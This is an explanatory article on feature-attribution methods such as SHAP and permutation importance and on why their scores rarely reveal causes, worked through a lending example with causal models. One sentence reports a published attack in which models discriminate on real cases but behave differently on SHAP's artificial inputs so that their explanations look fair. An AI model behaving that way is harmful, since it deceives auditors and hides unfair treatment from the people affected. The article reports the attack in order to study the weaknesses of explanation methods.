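# Feature attribution and causal explanation: why observational data rarely show what caused a model's prediction

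## Predictions, attributions and interventions

Feature attribution explains a predictive model's output by dividing it among the model's inputs. If a lender's model forecasts that an applicant will repay little, an attribution might assign most of the shortfall to a low bank balance and the rest to a modest salary. Readers could easily take this to mean that the low balance caused the rejection, that more money in the account would reverse it, or even that having a fuller account makes people repay. These are separate causal claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

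Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers describing a case and returns another number, the prediction. The variables in the list are features, and the outcome is the real-world quantity that the prediction should match. Developers fit a model by adjusting $f$ until its predictions are close to the outcomes in past records, and any variable associated with the outcome can serve that purpose. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give the example of yellow fingertips. Smokers tend to have them, so the stains may help a dentist predict gum disease, but scrubbing them off would not improve the patient's gums.

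Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender whose model has two features, annual salary and bank balance. With their score divided by ten, so that it can pass for a forecast of the dollars an applicant will repay, the model is

$$f = 0.1 \times \text{salary} + 0.5 \times \text{balance}.$$

The lender approves anyone whose forecast is at least 22,500 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 gets a forecast of 7,500 + 12,500 = 20,000, so the lender rejects them. The original example ends with the lender's decision. To add an outcome, suppose the lender later records how much each borrower repays.

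### Dividing a prediction among the features

The applicant wants to know why the forecast was 20,000. Any answer needs a point of comparison, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls the reference. A common choice is the average prediction. If applicants on average earn 80,000 and have 30,000 in the bank, the average forecast is 8,000 + 15,000 = 23,000. The shortfall to explain is then 3,000. A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each feature, that add up to this shortfall.

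The most widely used way to compute the scores comes from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members: let the members join one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put features in the place of team members and named the resulting family of methods SHAP. A feature "joins" when its value becomes known. For this to make sense there has to be a rule giving the model's expected output when only some of the features are known, and that rule is the value function, $v$. The simplest version fills in each unknown feature with values from the whole population of applicants. For the rejected applicant it gives these figures:

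| Features known | Expected forecast $v$ |
|---|---|
| None | 23,000 |
| Salary only | 7,500 + 15,000 = 22,500 |
| Balance only | 8,000 + 12,500 = 20,500 |
| Both | 20,000 |

Adding salary first lowers the forecast from 23,000 to 22,500, and adding balance then lowers it to 20,000. The contributions are therefore −500 for salary and −2,500 for balance. They are the same if balance is added first, so the averages are also −500 and −2,500. Together they account for the shortfall of 3,000.

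For $n$ features forming a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

The bracket holds what feature $i$ adds when the features in $T$ are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly those features come before $i$: there are $|T|!$ ways to arrange the ones before it and $(n-|T|-1)!$ ways to arrange the ones after. With two features both fractions equal one half, so for balance the formula reads

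$$\phi_{\text{balance}}=\tfrac12(20{,}500-23{,}000)+\tfrac12(20{,}000-22{,}500)=-2{,}500.$$

In any single order, the steps add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the prediction minus the average prediction, so the averaged steps add up to the same total. For an additive model like this one, each score can be computed directly as the feature's weight times its difference from the average, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[X_i])$. For balance, this is 0.5 × (25,000 − 30,000).

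The order in which features are added matters when they interact. If the model had an extra penalty of 1,000 that applied only once both values were known, the feature added second would be assigned all of it, and averaging over the two orders would assign 500 to each. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given value function, Shapley values are the only scores that add up exactly, are zero for absent features, and never fall when a change to the model makes a feature contribute more. The theorem does not specify which value function to use, and that choice can change the scores considerably when features correlate, as salary and balance do.

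The calculation used no data on repayment and no information about how applicants got their salaries or savings. The score of −2,500 depends only on the function $f$, one applicant and an average, so it would be the same even if bank balances had no effect on repayment.

### Structural causal models and the do-notation

To work out what would follow from a change in the world, one needs an account of how the values arise in the first place. A structural causal model provides one. In the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, it has an equation for every variable, stating how that variable comes about from its direct causes and from noise, meaning everything the model leaves out. Karimi and colleagues supply one such equation for their lender's customers, who save 30 percent of their salary. The other three below are additions for the sake of illustration:

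- certificate := chance (1 for applicants with a trade certificate, 0 for the rest)
- salary := 10,000 × certificate + other influences on pay
- balance := 0.3 × salary + thrift
- repayment := 0.25 × salary + 0.5 × thrift + chance

The sign ":=" means that salary helps determine the balance, not the reverse. Thrift is a habit that no lender records, measured here as the dollars it adds to a person's account. It averages 6,000 and is independent of salary. The rejected applicant, who has no certificate, has a balance of 25,000. Salary alone would account for 22,500 of that, so the applicant's thrift is 2,500.

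A causal graph shows the same model without the numbers. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Here, certificate has an arrow to salary, and salary and thrift each have arrows to balance and repayment. The missing arrows are at least as informative as the ones drawn. No arrow runs from balance to repayment, which assumes that the money in the account on the day of the application does not itself make anyone repay.

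Under these equations, no model with the same inputs could predict repayment better than the lender's. Thrift equals balance minus 0.3 × salary, and putting that into the repayment equation gives 0.25 × salary + 0.5 × (balance − 0.3 × salary), which simplifies to 0.1 × salary + 0.5 × balance, exactly the lender's $f$. Yet the model's weights are not causal effects. Balance has a weight of 0.5 but no effect on repayment, and salary has a weight of 0.1 although each extra dollar of it raises repayment by 0.25. Better data or a better algorithm would not make the weights match the effects, because the forecast is already right.

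This depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. $E[\text{repayment} \mid \text{balance} = b]$ is the average repayment among people who have a balance of $b$. $E[\text{repayment} \mid do(\text{balance} = b)]$ is the average repayment that would result if someone set everyone's balance to $b$. To compute the second average, one replaces the equation for balance with balance := $b$ and leaves the other equations unchanged.

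In the loan example, observing a balance and setting it lead to very different forecasts of repayment. Suppose salary has a standard deviation of 20,000 and thrift has one of 6,000. The best straight-line forecast of repayment from balance alone then rises by 2,000 for every 3,000 in the account, because a fuller account points to a higher salary and more thrift. Under $do(\text{balance} = b)$, the average repayment is 23,000 for every $b$, because someone else has put the money there and the balance no longer indicates anything about the account's owner. For salary, observing and setting agree. Everything that influences salary, including the certificate, affects repayment only through salary, so each extra dollar of pay goes with an extra 25 cents of repayment in either case. The problem of whether one can tell from records alone which of these situations applies is called identifiability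 and is discussed later.

Three positions in a causal graph are especially common. One is the confounder, a common cause of two other variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In an example from Bashir and colleagues, people who own more bookshelves may have less gum disease, because better-off people buy more books and see the dentist more often. In the loan example, thrift and salary both confound balance and repayment, but the lender has a record of salary and not of thrift.

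A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Being well off protects the gums partly because well-off people can afford dental care, which is the mediator. Similarly, a raise affects the lender's forecast partly through the balance, which grows as the applicant saves.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. For example, tooth decay and gum disease can both cause tooth loss. Among people who have lost a tooth, those without decay are more likely to have gum disease, even if the two conditions are unrelated in the general population. Holding a common effect fixed can produce a correlation between its causes or change an existing one. The lender's forecast is a collider of salary and balance. Across all applicants the two rise together, but among applicants whose forecast is exactly 20,000, a higher salary always comes with a lower balance.

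### Four questions behind "because of this feature"

Suppose that the lender's letter reads: "We declined your application because of your bank balance." At least four questions could lie behind that sentence.

1. Does the feature help predict the outcome?
2. Does changing the input value change the prediction?
3. Does changing the thing in the world change the prediction?
4. Does changing the thing in the world change the outcome?

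Whether a feature helps predict the outcome depends on what other information the forecaster has. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make this precise by comparing the lowest average error that a class of models can reach with and without the feature. The feature helps if leaving it out raises that error. Balance helps in this sense because the forecaster can infer thrift from balance and salary together. A trade certificate helps a forecaster who has no other information, since holders repay 2,500 more on average, but it adds nothing once salary and balance are known. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, say a stable correlation is good enough for prediction tasks, such as estimating future revenue for a finance department. They distinguish these from causal tasks, where someone means to act.

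Changing an input value does much less than changing a person's circumstances. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the two by using separate symbols for a person's true feature and the number that goes into the algorithm. An input intervention changes only the number. If a clerk types a salary of 85,000 instead of 75,000 and leaves the balance as it is, the forecast rises from 20,000 to 21,000. If the clerk types the true salary and a balance of 30,000, the forecast rises to 22,500 and the lender approves. The Shapley scores above consist entirely of such effects, averaged over other applicants' values. If the model also takes the certificate as a third input but gives it a weight of zero, ticking the box doesn't change the forecast.

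A feature can also change the prediction without helping to forecast the outcome. For example, a model fitted to too few records might put some weight on the last digit of the account number.

A real-world intervention changes the thing that the feature measures, along with whatever depends on it. If the applicant gets a raise of 10,000, the balance also rises by 3,000 once the savings have come in. The forecast gains 1,000 from the salary and 1,500 from the balance, reaches 22,500, and the lender approves. An adviser who experimented only with the inputs would have told the applicant to find a salary of 100,000, which is what it takes to reach the threshold with the balance held at 25,000. Karimi and colleagues use the example to show that advice can require far more effort than necessary if it ignores how one feature affects another. Changing the certificate input has no effect on the forecast,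 but earning a certificate raises the salary by 10,000, and with it the forecast by 2,500.

Interventions also differ in whether they change the outcome itself. The raise and the certificate each increase what the applicant will actually repay by 2,500. If the applicant instead borrows 5,000 from a relative and keeps it in the account until the lender decides, the forecast rises to 22,500 and the lender approves, but the expected repayment is still 20,000. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a response gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome, and improvement if it changes the outcome too. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) give a similar medical example in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, in which a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms and a visitor takes cough drops, which may change the diagnosis but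 don't affect the infection.

For the rejected applicant, the answers are as follows:

| Change | Does the feature help predict repayment, given the others? | Effect on forecast if only the input changes | Effect on forecast if the world changes | Effect on repayment if the world changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary up by 10,000 | Yes | +1,000 | +2,500 | +2,500 |
| Balance up by 5,000 | Yes | +2,500 | +2,500 | 0 |
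| Certificate obtained | No | 0 | +2,500 | +2,500 |

The three effect columns all differ. The columns on predicting repayment and on input changes do match in which features count, because the lender's model fits so well. They would not match if the model put some weight on the last digit of the account number. The attribution gave −2,500 to balance and −500 to salary, and with the same value function it would give zero to the certificate. A reader who treated those scores as a list of things to fix would start with the balance, the only one of the three changes that has no effect on repayment, and would leave out the certificate.

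The published terminology makes it easy to confuse different effects. Sarpong and Commey define a causal feature effect as a change in the prediction under an outside intervention on a feature. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature intervention effect as a change in the outcome, $E[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - E[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]$, with each feature standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Janzing and colleagues also write $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$, but their $Y$ is the algorithm's output and their $X$ is the number fed into it, so their notation refers to an intervention on the input, while *FADO*'s refers to one in the real world.

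The questions also differ in what is needed to answer them. Anyone who can run the model can test whether an input value matters by changing the value, rerunning the model and comparing the results. This requires no data about repayment and no theory of how people save. Testing whether a feature helps predict the outcome requires records of outcomes, but still no assumptions about causes. To work out how a real-world change would affect the forecast, the lender would have to know how salary, savings and certificates influence one another. To work out the effect on repayment, it would also have to know what makes people repay. The model contains neither piece of knowledge, so the lender has to get both from real-world experiments or from assumptions like those in the four equations above.

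## Why a feature can get credit although removing it changes nothing

In the lender's additive model, a feature's Shapley value matches the effect of replacing that feature with its average. The balance scored −2,500, and replacing it with the average balance raises the forecast by 2,500. When features interact, a feature's Shapley value can be completely different from the effect of replacing it.

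### Either sign or both signs

Suppose another lender is considering two models that use two warning signs, a missed payment ($x_1$) and an overdrawn account ($x_2$). Each feature is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent, and an output of 1 means that the model predicts refusal. The either-sign model, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, predicts refusal if at least one sign is present. The both-signs model, $f = x_1 x_2$, predicts refusal only if both are present. For an applicant with both signs, either model outputs 1. With both features at their reference value of 0, either model outputs 0, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

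| Signs known to be present | Either-sign model | Both-signs model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 1 | 0 |
| Overdrawn account only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the either-sign model, the first sign added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. In the both-signs model, the first sign changes nothing, and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each sign comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both models.

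If we remove the missed payment but leave the overdrawn account, the model that predicts refusal when either sign is present still predicts refusal, while the model that requires both signs switches to approval. Nobody could have predicted from the scores which would happen.

Writing out the formula for two features shows where the information went:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

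The left bracket is the effect of adding the missed payment to a clean application, and the right bracket is the effect of removing it from the actual application. These effects are 1 and 0 in the either-sign model and 0 and 1 in the both-signs model, so their average is 1/2 in both models.

A feature can also score zero even though removing it would change the prediction. Suppose a fraud check outputs 1, flagging an application, when exactly one of two linked boxes is ticked. It outputs 0 for an applicant who ticks both, just as it does for one who ticks neither. Starting with neither ticked, adding the first box raises the output by 1 and adding the second lowers it by 1, so each box's average contribution over the two possible orders is zero. But if the applicant unticked either box, the application would be flagged.

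The exact tie between the lender's two models depends on the reference values. If each sign occurs independently in 10 percent of applicants, and the value function fills in unknown signs from that population, the scores are 0.405 each in the either-sign model and 0.495 each in the both-signs model. The scores differ because the models' average outputs differ (0.19 and 0.01, respectively). Erasing one sign in the either-sign model still does not change its output.

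Lawyers know this as a problem with the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one event was enough to cause it. In an example from Chockler and Halpern's *Explaining Image Classifiers*, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. If one match is enough to burn the forest, it would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, so neither match passes the test. If the fire needs two matches, each match passes the test.

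Their definition of an actual cause deals with this by allowing several events to form a cause together. Roughly, a set of events is a cause if changing all of them would have prevented the outcome and changing only some of them would not. If either of two lit matches was enough to start a fire, the cause is the pair, but if the fire needed both, each match is a cause by itself. They treat sufficiency separately, asking whether certain values guarantee the outcome in all the circumstances under consideration.

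Each warning sign is sufficient but not necessary for refusal in the either-sign model, and necessary but not sufficient in the both-signs model. The left bracket in the formula measures something like sufficiency, starting from a clean application, and the right bracket measures necessity, so a single number per feature has to combine the two.

### What removing a feature can mean

So far removal has meant setting a 1 to a 0, which is natural for a warning sign. For most features there is no obvious equivalent, and most models cannot run with an input missing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods, SHAP among them, that work by simulating the removal of features, and these methods disagree about what to put in the gap. The choice can reverse the sign of the result. For the rejected applicant from the previous section, whose forecast was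 20,000, removing the bank balance in four different ways gives these figures:

| Way of removing the balance | Forecast without it | Credit to the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 7,500 | +12,500 |
| Set it to the average, 30,000 | 22,500 | −2,500 |
| Draw it from all applicants and average the forecasts | 22,500 | −2,500 |
| Delete the column and retrain | 21,750 | −1,750 |

**Setting the feature to a fixed value** shows only what the model would output if this input had that value instead. The applicant's savings help compared with an empty account but hurt compared with an average one. Both results are correct, but the choice of comparison is often arbitrary. A feature that equals its reference value gets no credit. If the reference for an image is black, the black pixels score zero even when the object in the picture is black. An average can also be a value that nobody has,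 such as 0.1 missed payments. Covert and colleagues note that using the average in place of a whole range of values is strictly justified only if the features are independent and the model is linear. Some image methods blur a region instead, but this can leave some of the information in place, since a blurred photograph can still show a mountain.

**Drawing values from the data** avoids having to pick one number. It shows how this prediction differs from the model's average output when the feature's value is unknown. Methods differ over whether the draws should depend on the features that are still known, which the next section discusses. If the draws ignore those features, the model has to process impossible cases. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model with a third feature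 that is always the product of the other two. Almost any random draw for that feature breaks the rule, so the explanation depends on outputs that the training data did not shape. They also describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that a common SHAP algorithm generates, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

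Suppose the bank records every overdraft as a missed payment and every missed payment as an overdraft, so the two warning signs always occur together. The either-sign and both-signs models then give the same output for every real applicant. They differ only when exactly one sign is present, so the test that told them apart would now depend entirely on how each model handles an impossible input.

**Permuting the column** means shuffling one feature's values among all the cases and measuring how much the model's error increases. This shows how much the model's overall accuracy depends on having the right value in each row, but not how much any single prediction does. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It takes little computation because the model doesn't need retraining, and it became very popular.

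Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explained why measuring a feature's importance by shuffling its values can mislead. Shuffling breaks the links between features, so a dataset that records sex and pregnancy will contain pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate to them. To measure the effect, they simulated outcomes from ten features with known weights and gave two of them a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a weight 20 percent larger. When all the features were independent, the rankings were right. The rankings from a linear model were right in both cases, because the simulated relationship was itself linear and the model could extrapolate it correctly.

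In a smaller simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features. The forest learned this well enough where there were data. But there were no data where one feature was high and the other low, and there its predictions began to vary with the irrelevant feature. Permutation placed many points in those regions.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to SHAP and several other methods, and propose restricted ways of shuffling. In one, the analyst rescales each feature to a bell curve, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the part the prediction misses, and undoes the rescaling. They prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the real data if the rescaled features are jointly normal. They report that their measures identify the important variables far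 better than unrestricted shuffling.

With this restriction, however, the score measures only the information that a feature has and the others lack. If the two warning signs always occur together, shuffling either one under the restriction changes nothing, so both score zero, even in a model that uses them both.

Deleting the column and retraining avoids impossible inputs. It is the previous section's test of whether a feature helps predict the outcome. But it produces a different model, so it reveals little about how the original model treated the applicant. Without the balance, the best forecast of repayment is 0.25 × salary + 3,000. The weight on salary rises from 0.1 to 0.25 because salary now also accounts for some of what the balance predicted.

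Permuting a feature and retraining without it can give very different figures even when both are done correctly. In the loan example, permuting the balance raises the mean squared error by 36 million squared dollars, while deleting it and retraining raises the error by only 9 million. A factor of two in this fourfold gap arises because the original model still uses the shuffled balance, which is now noise, whereas the retrained model is fitted to the remaining features. The other factor of two comes from the correlation between balance and salary.

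Hooker and Mentch found the same pattern in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its values, but as quite unimportant when they retrained the model on the shuffled column, presumably because other features, such as the season, could provide much of the same information. Retraining therefore brings back overdetermination in another form. If two columns are duplicates, deleting either one doesn't hurt the retrained model, though deleting both might ruin it. They advise removing pairs of features as well as single ones, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

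Correlated features also make it uncertain which model training will produce. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short proof, checked in the proof-verification program Lean, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which is that several models predict about equally well while relying on different features. Suppose one good model relies more on the missed payment and another relies more on the overdraft. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change if retraining replaces one model with the other. A ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unranked.

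### What can be inferred from the scores alone

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024) that pairs like the either-sign and both-signs models exist for practically any question about how a flexible model responds to a small change in one input.

The theorems concern attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the actual one.

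A further assumption is that some of the reference cases lie outside the range of values the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. Another is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces elsewhere. This holds for ordinary neural networks but not for linear models, whose scores do show how the model behaves.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a model uses only the bank balance, and the reference is a single person with 60,000 in the bank. By completeness, the score for an applicant with 25,000 must be $f(25{,}000) - f(60{,}000)$. Suppose one model forecasts 20,000 for the applicant and 22,500 for the reference person, and its forecast rises as the balance increases from 25,000. A second model makes the same two forecasts, but its forecast first falls and then rises between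 them. The balance gets a score of −2,500 in both models, but a slightly higher balance would raise the applicant's forecast in the first model and lower it in the second.

The same construction works for a model with many inputs, because the model may depend on only one of them, and linearity then makes that input's score the same as if it were the only input. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any score and any local behaviour, some model has both. Two models can also behave identically around the applicant but have different scores, because they differ far away.

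To turn this into a statement about users, they considered every possible rule for answering a yes-or-no question about a model from its scores. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the probability that it answers no when the truth is no, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The main theorem is that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

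Tossing a coin does equally well, achieving 1/2 for each. The result covers two common uses of attributions: finding out whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better prediction, and checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to summarize the work as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The two methods' scores are uninformative about small changes partly because they add up to the right total. The model's slope at the applicant's own values, which does not add up to anything in particular, gives the correct answer if the change is small enough.

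These are worst-case guarantees, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how the score behaves on average across models. For a simple family of curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under mild conditions on the reference cases the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

They then trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For each network they took 20 test cases, moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image results matter less because each feature was a single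 pixel, and people rarely use an attribution to learn the effect of brightening one pixel. The tabular tests are closer to how people use these methods, although the networks were small.

A recent experiment with larger image features also found little connection between attribution scores and what models had learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog images and 20 percent of the cat images. In a second version, it appeared on half of each, and a third version had no watermark.

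Networks trained on the lopsided version relied on the watermark, since their chance of ranking a random dog image above a random cat image fell from 92 to 79 percent when the watermark no longer went with dogs. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark about equally in all the networks, including those trained without it. The watermark's presence on the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in its attribution score, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3 percent. The highlighting also weakened considerably when the researchers encoded bright areas as small numbers instead of large ones.

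The study did not test whether removing the mark changes a network's prediction. An unfamiliar mark may well affect the prediction, so the scores were not necessarily wrong about the individual images. But they would have been a poor way to find out which networks had learned the shortcut.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model to find out. For the lender with two warning signs, this takes four runs, one for each row of the table above. For a continuous feature, they suppose that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input. A user who tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the original can then detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ with

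$$\text{sensitivity} = 1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and no false alarms. With $L = 1$, five runs are enough to detect a response of 0.01 to a change of up to 0.05 more than 90 percent of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that the user varies together, and for ten features the same task takes roughly 20,000 runs. Nor does querying settle which inputs are worth trying. If the warning signs always occur together, running the model on an applicant with only one of them gives a definite answer about a person who cannot exist.

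### Credit as a division

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that an attribution is meant to divide a total among the features that produced it, so judging it by what happens when one feature is removed applies the wrong standard. Covert and colleagues argued for dividing credit before the impossibility theorems appeared. They point out that scores based on removing one feature at a time can be close to zero for every feature in a correlated group, even if the group as a whole matters a great deal.

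The either-sign model has the same problem even when the signs are uncorrelated. Removing either sign alone gives it a score of 0, as if nothing had caused the refusal. In the both-signs model, each sign has a removal score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the change to be explained. The Shapley values are 1/2 for each sign in both models, which accounts for the whole change and treats interchangeable features alike. Other averages can leave part of the change unassigned. For example, the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset of the other features. If there are three warning signs and any one is enough for refusal, it assigns 1/4 to each sign and leaves a quarter of the refusal unassigned.

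This is a good defence of Shapley values as a way to share out a total, but it is less convincing about how the scores relate to removal, because they are built entirely from the effects of removing features. Covert and colleagues describe these methods as summaries of many "subtractive counterfactuals", a term from psychology for imagining a situation with one element taken away. Each step in a Shapley calculation is such a comparison. Averaging hides which comparisons made a difference, which is what matters for the applicant with two warning signs. With only a few features, a lender could report the effect of adding each sign to an application with neither and the effect of removing it from the actual one, alongside the average of the two.

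People also use the scores to judge what removing a feature would do, whether or not the scores were designed for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in *Nature* by Liu and colleagues on which eligibility rules for cancer trials could be relaxed. The study took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how much the treatment changes the risk of death. But a score near zero can also come from effects that cancel, as it did for the two tick boxes. A more direct check is to drop the rule and recompute the hazard ratio, then do the same for combinations of rules. Combinations matter because if two rules exclude the same patients, dropping either one alone leaves the hazard ratio unchanged, even if dropping both would change it.

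## How Shapley values treat correlated features

A value function that fills in an unknown feature with values from the data can draw them from all cases or only from cases that match the known features. For example, if a lender knows that an applicant's account is overdrawn but not whether they have missed a payment, it could draw the missing entry from all applicants or only from those with overdrawn accounts. Both choices give the same scores if the two features are independent, but if they are correlated, the choice can determine whether a feature that the model never uses gets any credit.

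### Two value functions and one example

Write $x_T$ for the applicant's values of the features in a set $T$, and $X_{\bar T}$ for the remaining features, which vary from person to person. The conditional value function is the model's average output among people who share the applicant's known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(T)=E[f(X)\mid X_T=x_T].$$

The interventional value function, which many papers call marginal, keeps the known values and draws the other features from the whole population regardless of them:

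$$v_{\text{int}}(T)=E[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})].$$

Both equal the average output when no feature values are known and the prediction when all are known. The two sets of Shapley values therefore add up to the same total and differ only in how they divide it among the features.

The two warning signs are again a missed payment ($X_1$) and an overdrawn account ($X_2$). This time, 45 percent of applicants have both signs, 45 percent have neither, 5 percent have only the missed payment, and 5 percent have only the overdrawn account. The model outputs $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$, so it predicts refusal for anyone who has missed a payment. Its average output is 0.5, because half of all applicants have missed a payment. For an applicant with both signs the output is 1, so the Shapley values of the two features must add up to the difference, 0.5.

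| Signs known to be present | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment only | 1 | 1 |
| Overdrawn account only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one row. If only the overdraft is known, the interventional function draws the payment record from all applicants, half of whom have missed a payment. The conditional function draws it from applicants with overdrafts, 90 percent of whom have. The interventional scores are

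$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.30,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.20.$$

The conditional split becomes more even as the correlation gets stronger. If the signs agree with probability $a$, the scores are $0.75-a/2$ and $a/2-0.25$, so both are 0.25 when the signs always agree. Conditional scores can also be negative. An applicant who has missed a payment but has no overdraft gets 0.70 for the missed payment and −0.20 for having no overdraft, because applicants without an overdraft usually have a clean payment record.

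The interventional scores help identify which inputs the program uses. The overdraft correctly scores 0 because changing that entry never changes the output. The conditional scores help measure how much each fact reveals about the prediction. A clerk who can see only the overdraft should expect a refusal with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. That could matter to an auditor checking whether the payment record stands in for something the bank has promised not to use. Neither set of scores shows what would happen if the applicant paid off the overdraft.

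### A definition and its approximation

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they proposed a simplifying assumption that the features are independent, which makes the conditional function equal to the interventional one. Kernel SHAP, their method for models of any type, relies on this assumption, so when features are correlated it estimates interventional Shapley values instead of the conditional ones in the definition.

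Other researchers soon tried to compute the original definition properly. The most obvious method is to average the model's output over people in the data who share the applicant's known values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that this method can give every feature the same score, whatever the model does. If nobody else in the data earns exactly 75,013 dollars, the average for that salary covers only the applicant. If all of the applicant's values are unique, whichever feature comes first identifies the applicant completely and gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so the scores are equal. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

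They also fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to records of 442 patients. Seven of its ten features had a weight of zero, but the conditional method still gave those seven credit. Since each value function has its own Shapley values, they concluded that the uniqueness proof, which people often cite as the reason to use Shapley values, does not single out any one method.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead warned that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP to estimate the conditional averages. One of their techniques fits a multivariate normal distribution to the features and uses the known values to infer the distribution of the others.

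### The case for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and should have been the definition, so efforts to approximate the original definition more closely were making SHAP worse. Their main example is the model above with signs that always agree, where the unused feature gets half of the credit. This is consistent with Shapley's guarantee that a player who never contributes anything receives nothing, because the guarantee applies to the value function rather than the model. In the 90 percent example, learning about the overdraft raises $v_{\text{cond}}$ from 0.5 to 0.9, so the overdraft contributes to the value function even though the model never uses it.

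They then argue from causes. Asking how much an input contributes means asking what happens to the output when someone fixes that input. Seeing that an account is overdrawn makes a missed payment more likely, but typing a 1 into the overdraft field does nothing to the field for missed payments. Because they treat a person's circumstances and the numbers in the program as separate variables, they can draw a causal graph with an arrow from each circumstance to its input and from each input to the output. Fixing an input removes the arrow that leads into it and leaves the other inputs as they were. In this graph

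$$E[\text{output}\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=E[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})],$$

which is the interventional value function. The formula holds whatever the causal relations among the circumstances are. It requires only that the inputs determine the output, and for a computer program this is certain.

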